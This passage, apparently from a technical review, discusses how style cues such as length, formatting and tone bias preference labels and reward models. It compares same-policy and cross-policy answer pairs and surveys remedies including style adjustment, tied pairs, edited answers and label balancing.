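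In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adapting the reward model to unlabelled answers from the current policy also improved training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give less direct evidence in *RewardBench 2* that a changing policy is harder to score. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' accuracy on their benchmark. That accuracy predicted results with PPO poorly, especially when the reward model and the policy had different base models or training prompts. Those mismatches concern the reward model's origin rather than who wrote the completions in its training data.

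A reward can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B using a judge model's calibrated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 25,600 samples per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and answers grew longer without receiving more reward. However, the tasks had answer keys, and correctness may be a more stable target than general preference.

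A pool of several policies should protect a reward model somewhat, because it covers a wider range of answers from the start. But any fixed dataset can become outdated once the policy being trained writes something none of the dataset's sources would have written.

### When one sibling affects the other

Sibling studies also assume that one child's exposure doesn't affect the other's outcome. If it does, epidemiologists speak of interference. Kristensen and colleagues write Y_1(x_1, x_2) for the first sibling's outcome when the two exposures are x_1 and x_2. The sibling estimate then approaches the average, over families whose siblings differ in exposure, of

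Y_1(1, 0) − Y_1(0, 1)

The within-pair estimate compares being the only exposed sibling with being the only unexposed one. If exposure lowers a child's outcome by 150 and having an exposed sibling lowers it by 50, the estimate is −150 − (−50) = −100. This understates the effect of the child's own exposure (−150) and, by more, the effect on each child of exposing both (−200).

Kristensen and colleagues compare the problem to a cross-over trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in random order. The first treatment may still be acting during the second period, which is called carry-over. If the two treatments carry over equally, the effects cancel. If not, half the difference between the carry-over effects ends up in the estimate. In a sibling study, the other sibling stands in for the missing first period, and the whole difference ends up in the estimate.

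In an example from Kristensen and colleagues, 2,515 pairs of twins reported on family conflict and rated their quality of life from 1 to 10. In the 583 pairs where only one twin reported high conflict, that twin's rating was 0.28 points lower on average. But reweighting the data to estimate the effect of high conflict for both twins compared with neither gave an increase of 0.17 points. Without the eight observations with the largest weights, the increase was 0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. Conflict may feel worse to a twin whose sibling doesn't notice it, or the effect may differ in the pairs that disagree. The model behind the weights may also be wrong.

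Conditional logistic regression, which underlies the Bradley-Terry model, has a related problem. According to *What Is the Causal Interpretation of Sibling Comparison Designs?* (Petersen and Lange, 2020), it estimates an effect on the whole sibling group, not on an individual. A weight estimated from preference labels therefore describes how changing the pair changes the verdict on it. Using that weight to score a single completion assumes that the annotator would value the completion the same way whatever it was compared with.

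### Judging two answers side by side

That assumption fails if a plain answer looks dull next to a confident one. Suppose an answer's apparent quality is its own minus a fraction c of its partner's, and the same holds for style with a fraction d. The log-odds that the first answer wins are then

(1 + c)bΔX + (1 + d)gΔC

where bΔX and gΔC are the differences in quality and style that the annotator would perceive if she rated each answer alone. If c and d are equal, she only seems more decisive. If c is 0.1 and d is 0.5, style counts for 36% more relative to quality than it would in separate ratings. Pairwise labels alone can't reveal this, so researchers need ratings of single answers as well.

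Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, collected side-by-side verdicts and separate scores from four open judge models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and rewrote each judge's less-preferred answer to make it more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position doesn't explain the difference.

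Separate scores may look more stable than side-by-side judgments only because the scale is coarse. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of side-by-side comparisons. Coarseness less easily explains the results of another test. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs in which one answer broke some of the instructions, and made only that answer more assertive. Side-by-side accuracy fell sharply, especially when the answer broke just one or two of the three instructions, while accuracy based on separate scores barely changed.

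*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) argues for comparing answers directly. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two side by side. The separate scores took only about 20 different values, and in 3,662 pairs they were tied although one answer was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs side by side, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

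The two results are compatible. A judge comparing two answers nearly always picks a winner, which helps when one answer is better and does harm when neither is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models scored paired answers separately, and the scores within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when comparing the answers, but many of these verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question. Same-policy pairs contain more near-ties, so this error should affect them more.

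It's less clear whether comparison creates a bias or exposes one. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge speech. For one judge, raising the volume didn't change the score, but the louder clip won 59% of direct comparisons. Another judge gave most clips the same score after a second of silence was added, but preferred the padded clip in only 7% of direct comparisons. The judges may already have had these preferences, with a whole-number scale too coarse to show them.

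Tripathi and colleagues have more direct evidence that the ranking of two answers depends on what other answers are shown. They asked Llama 3 models to rank three answers from UltraFeedback and then replaced one of them. The order of the two remaining answers reversed in 10.5% to 17.0% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% to 13.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some reversals are probably chance, because the judge may have had no consistent preference between two similar answers.

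There is less evidence about human judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which comparison made both people and models more sensitive to length and tone, but adds that adversarial answers fool separate scoring more easily. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winners of comparisons were longer, and models that won more tended to do worse on safety-related ratings. Those ratings covered accuracy and harm rather than overall preference, so the results may differ because of what judges were asked, not because they compared answers in one case and rated them in the other.

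Contrast effects can affect any side-by-side comparison. Two samples from one policy usually have a similar tone, which leaves less style to contrast, but no known study has measured whether this makes the labels more reliable. The effect of order is easier to predict. Suppose a judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first and otherwise scores accurately. If quality gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points in cross-policy pairs, and same-policy pairs have half the variance, swapping the order would reverse 20% of the cross-policy verdicts and 28% of the same-policy ones. Developers can find these cases by judging every pair in both orders, but discarding them as ties removes a larger share of the same-policy data.

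## How can preference data keep the benefit and limit the cost?

Same-policy pairs still differ in length and formatting, and many of their labels are close to guesses. Most fixes for these problems also work on cross-policy data.

### Adjusting for measured style

A team that can measure a style cue can include it in the statistical model of the labels. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena describes how it did this for the site's rankings. The fit has the form

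P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_1z_1 + γ_2z_2 + γ_3z_3 + γ_4z_4)

where β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings. The four z terms are the differences between the answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ terms are their weights. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total and then standardised, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens do not.

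Length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature had a weight above 0.031. Between two equally rated models, an answer longer by one standard deviation on this scale would win 56% of the time. With the adjustment, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 10th and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

Because every model has its own rating, a model's average style can't affect the γ weights. The weights come mostly from differences between one model's answers, which same-policy pairs also keep. A team with cross-policy data can therefore get part of the benefit of a same-policy design by giving each model its own term. To train a reward model this way, the team would include the model and style terms during training and drop them when scoring new answers.

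The main danger of controlling for length is removing real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose voters don't care about length itself, but a model's longer answers tend to be better by 0.2 points per unit of length. The fit gives length a weight of 0.2, and a model whose answers average one unit longer loses 0.2 points, even if its answers were better by that much.

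*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. A response with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the statistical model. The increase fell to 19% when the model also included other formatting, and to 11% when it included length and wording as well. These features occur together so often that their separate weights mean little.

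The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Small datasets also make the weights on style features imprecise. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model, and people voted on the results in two rounds. The analysis used Chatbot Arena's four style features, which have been part of that site's default ranking since May 2025. The weight on length was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, while the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. The intervals around these estimates are wide because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes.

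Adjustment also can't show whether a longer answer deserved to win. The model that gained the most between the rounds, even after adjustment, had increased its median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens. Its first answers may have been too short to be useful, or the adjustment may have been too weak.

### Ties with a random winner

Adjustment works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Moya and colleagues instead add ties (pairs of answers with equal content but different style) to the training data and choose the winner of each pair at random.

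Suppose a model scores answer A one point above answer B only because A has more bullet points, and so gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the random label favours A, training widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B winning. If the label favours B, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. On average, the gap shrinks until the two scores are equal. The weight on quality stays the same because the answers don't differ in quality.

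The average loss on a tie with score gap m is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. In the simplest case of their linear theory, if ties make up a share t of the data and their squared style differences are k times as large as in the ordinary pairs, the weight on style falls to at most

(1 − t)/(1 − t + tk)

of its former size. With a quarter of the data as ties, this is 75% for k = 1 and 38% for k = 5, so ties with a strong contrast in style are worth more. Thornley and colleagues report the same pattern in the hotel test, where ordinary DPO scored 64% once the style cues were reversed. Adding ties with little contrast raised this to 77%, and adding ties with strong contrast raised it to 87%.

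In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues looked for the most useful ties by training a model with ordinary DPO and picking the ties where its score gaps were largest, since a model learns nothing from a tie with no gap. They then trained a new copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus the chosen ties.

One of their tests used same-policy pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer from the same model. In most pairs, the researchers inserted more emojis into the safe answer. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. The table shows accuracy when the style cue pointed to the wrong answer.

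| Test | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on this version of the hotel test was 30.5%. In the emoji test, adding all the ties lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is natural, because emojis helped predict the labels on those pairs.

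Better accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies less on style. When Moya and colleagues continued training the existing model instead of starting again, adding all the ties raised its accuracy on pairs with uninformative emojis from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the average squared score gap between an answer with emojis and the same answer without them rose from 20.7 to 24.7.

These researchers knew what the style cue was and could change it while keeping the content the same. For ordinary data, Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators declare ties and keeping those pairs instead of discarding them. But in some declared ties, one answer is better and the other has the more attractive style. Labelling those pairs at random would teach the model the annotator's trade-off between quality and style. In reply to a reader, Thornley and colleagues agree that ties can't make a model's judgement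 better than the judgement used to find them.

Tied pairs can also do harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding them to ordinary DPO worsened performance on translation and summarisation. Two variants of DPO that model the probability of a tie avoided this decline.

Sampling both answers from the same policy should easily produce ties, because many of the answers will be similar in quality. A developer should probably label the closest pairs at random instead of having a judge choose. Thornley and colleagues warn that style is especially likely to sway such close decisions.

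### Editing one answer

Developers can also make the pairs they want by editing answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to change mainly one attribute that matters for quality. If the edit changes only accuracy, for example, neither length nor tone can explain the preference label.

Edits rarely change only the property they target. Suppose that correcting an error usually adds ten words. The corrected answer always wins, so length predicts nearly every label, and a reward model could learn to reward length. Even a small difference can have a large effect if it consistently favors the same side, as when Geng and colleagues used winners with one extra heading. If a second model edits only the winner, the two answers also no longer come from the same policy, and the editor's style marks the better one.

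One precaution is to correct errors in half the answers and insert errors into the other half. If every edit adds about ten words, the longer answer wins half the time. The precaution fails if accurate statements need more words than false ones, because inserting an error would then shorten the answer.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* deals with leftover style differences by adding ties. It pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them equally good. A model that has learned to score bullet points highly should then learn to give them no credit in an irrelevant answer. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover ties between answers written for other prompts, because such answers usually differ in content as well as style.

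Edited pairs are also similar enough to risk likelihood displacement in DPO, so they are safer for training a separate reward model.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Sometimes the winning answers have to come from an outside source, for instance when a model is learning new facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) took a model already trained on new documents and paired a reference answer as the winner with the model's own answer as the loser. In one dataset, about two-thirds of the losers were factually correct, so ordinary DPO penalized correct answers for their style.

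Their method asks a judge model whether each losing answer is factually correct. If it is wrong, the pair keeps its label. If it is correct, the pair differs only in style, and the method reverses the label. With p as the share of pairs whose loser is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of

p/(1 − p)

If two pairs in five have a wrong loser, each of the three reversed pairs gets a weight of 2/3. Together they push against the reference style as hard as the other two pairs push towards it (3 × 2/3 = 2).

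Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories, which the model had to answer from memory. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training and 59.2% at their method's best checkpoint. Ordinary DPO never exceeded 56.8%, and a variant that corrects only for length reached 57.3%. Over three training runs, their method's best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The gain is therefore modest relative to the variation between runs.

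The difference was larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.2% with the new method and fell to 73.8% with ordinary DPO.

The results don't prove that cancelling style was responsible. Reversing a pair also raises the probability of a correct answer that the model wrote itself, which could help regardless of style. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. As a side effect of the method, 14% of the final QuALITY model's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

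Same-policy pairs have no fixed difference between an outside style and the model's own, so this method has less to cancel. Random labels may work better for these pairs because they don't require the style difference to be constant.

### Balancing sources

A team that wants answers from several models can choose its pairs so that each model wins as often as it loses against each rival, as Yang and colleagues recommend for EmoPrefer. If the team does this separately for each type of prompt, the models' names no longer predict the label.

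Balancing can make the data much less informative. If model A beats model B in 80 of 100 pairs, the team can keep all 20 of B's wins but only 20 of A's. It could instead keep every pair and give each of A's wins a quarter of the weight, which is about as informative as 64 equally weighted pairs.

Balancing also concentrates labelling errors. If one label in ten is wrong, A was really better in 87.5 of the 100 pairs, and about 44% of B's recorded wins are mistakes. Balancing then raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 23%. Same-policy pairs are balanced from the start and don't have this problem.

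Like same-policy sampling, balancing leaves any correlation between style and quality within a single model's answers.

### Repeating labels

Asking several people about the same pair reduces random errors. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But five labels on one pair are generally no better for estimating the weights in a Bradley-Terry model than one label on each of five similar pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for test sets, for finding ties and for measuring how noisy the labels are.

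Majority voting doesn't correct a taste that annotators share. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the majority in a group of five will prefer it 68% of the time. This exaggerates the taste for length, so it is better to train on the share of votes for each answer.

Sometimes annotators have no consensus preference. *TasteRoute* (2026), a study of generated videos, gives an example in which three annotators found every video acceptable but each had a different favourite. Their majority preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cycles occurred in 7% of the sets of videos.

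### A check for a data team

The remedy a team needs depends on where its style differences come from. The team can find out by sampling, say, four answers from each of five models for 500 prompts. The 20 answers to each prompt can form 30 same-policy pairs and 160 cross-policy pairs.

The team should begin by estimating how much of the variation in length and quality lies between models. For each prompt, it calculates the variance among each model's answers and the variance of the models' averages. It then corrects the variance of the averages, because averages of four answers also differ by chance. Suppose the variance in length is 8,000 squared words within models and 5,000 for the averages. Chance contributes 8,000/4 = 2,000, which leaves 3,000 between models. The share between models is 3,000/(8,000 + 3,000), or 27%.

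*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a different score, a judge model's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a test. Which model wrote the text accounted for 11.25% of the variance in that score.

To estimate the variance in quality, the team should have two independent raters score every answer and use the covariance between their scores instead of the variance of one rater's scores. This removes random rating errors, but not a preference for length that both raters share. If differences between models account for 27% of the variance in length and 50% of the variance in quality, the bias ratio from the sibling formula is 0.73/0.50, or about 1.5. Same-policy pairs would then increase the bias in an analysis that ignores length.

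Next, the team has the same judge label a random sample of cross-policy and same-policy pairs. It trains a simple classifier to predict the winner from length, formatting and wording alone, and tests it on new prompts. High accuracy on cross-policy pairs and near-chance accuracy on same-policy pairs would suggest that the source was the main cue. If accuracy is high on both, either the judge favors the style or the style correlates with quality within each model.

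Lower accuracy on same-policy pairs is weak evidence by itself, because noisier labels are harder to predict from any information. The team should compare the classifier with a reward model given the full text of the same pairs, and can also shuffle the style features between pairs to measure the classifier's score without real information. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the models' names in EmoPrefer, the score of their names-only predictor fell from 65.5 to 47.3.

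### Comparing the style weights

The last step is to train the same reward model once on same-policy pairs and once on cross-policy pairs, for the same prompts. The same-policy set may need up to twice as many labels for equal precision. For a model with separate weights for quality and length, the comparison might come out in one of these ways (the numbers are invented):

| Training pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length relative to quality |
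|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Same-policy, less reliance on length | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Same-policy, both weights lower | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Same-policy, only quality lower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

If only the weight on length falls, the source of the answers probably contributed to that weight, and same-policy pairs are helping. If nothing changes, the weight probably comes from the judge's taste or from quality that the scores don't measure, so allowing ties or giving annotators clearer instructions is more promising.

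If both weights fall by the same proportion, the likely cause is careless labelling. The reward model would still rank answers exactly as before, but a team that checked only the length weight and saw it fall by a third might conclude that the design had removed a third of the bias.

The hardest result to interpret is a fall in only the weight on quality. Same-policy pairs may have removed confounding, but measurement error can cause the same fall, as it can in sibling studies. If the quality scores have a reliability of 0.8, and the scores of two responses from the same policy correlate at 0.5, a true weight of 0.5 is estimated at about 0.4 with cross-policy pairs and 0.3 with same-policy pairs. The team can use the second rater's scores to correct both estimates for random error. If the gap between them disappears, the errors explain it. If it remains, confounding by source is more plausible,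 though the weight of quality may also differ between the two kinds of pair.

Large reward models don't have a separate weight for length, so the team has to test them with rewritten answers. *DynaCF* (2026) does this by replacing the winning answer with a version that has the same content but plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone. It then measures how much the winner's lead over the loser changes and whether the loser now scores higher.

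The team should divide this change by the change in score from inserting a factual error into the same answer, because one reward model may use a wider range of scores than another. People should also check a sample of the rewrites. If shortening an answer removes something useful, a good reward model should lower the answer's score, and the test would wrongly count the drop as reliance on style.
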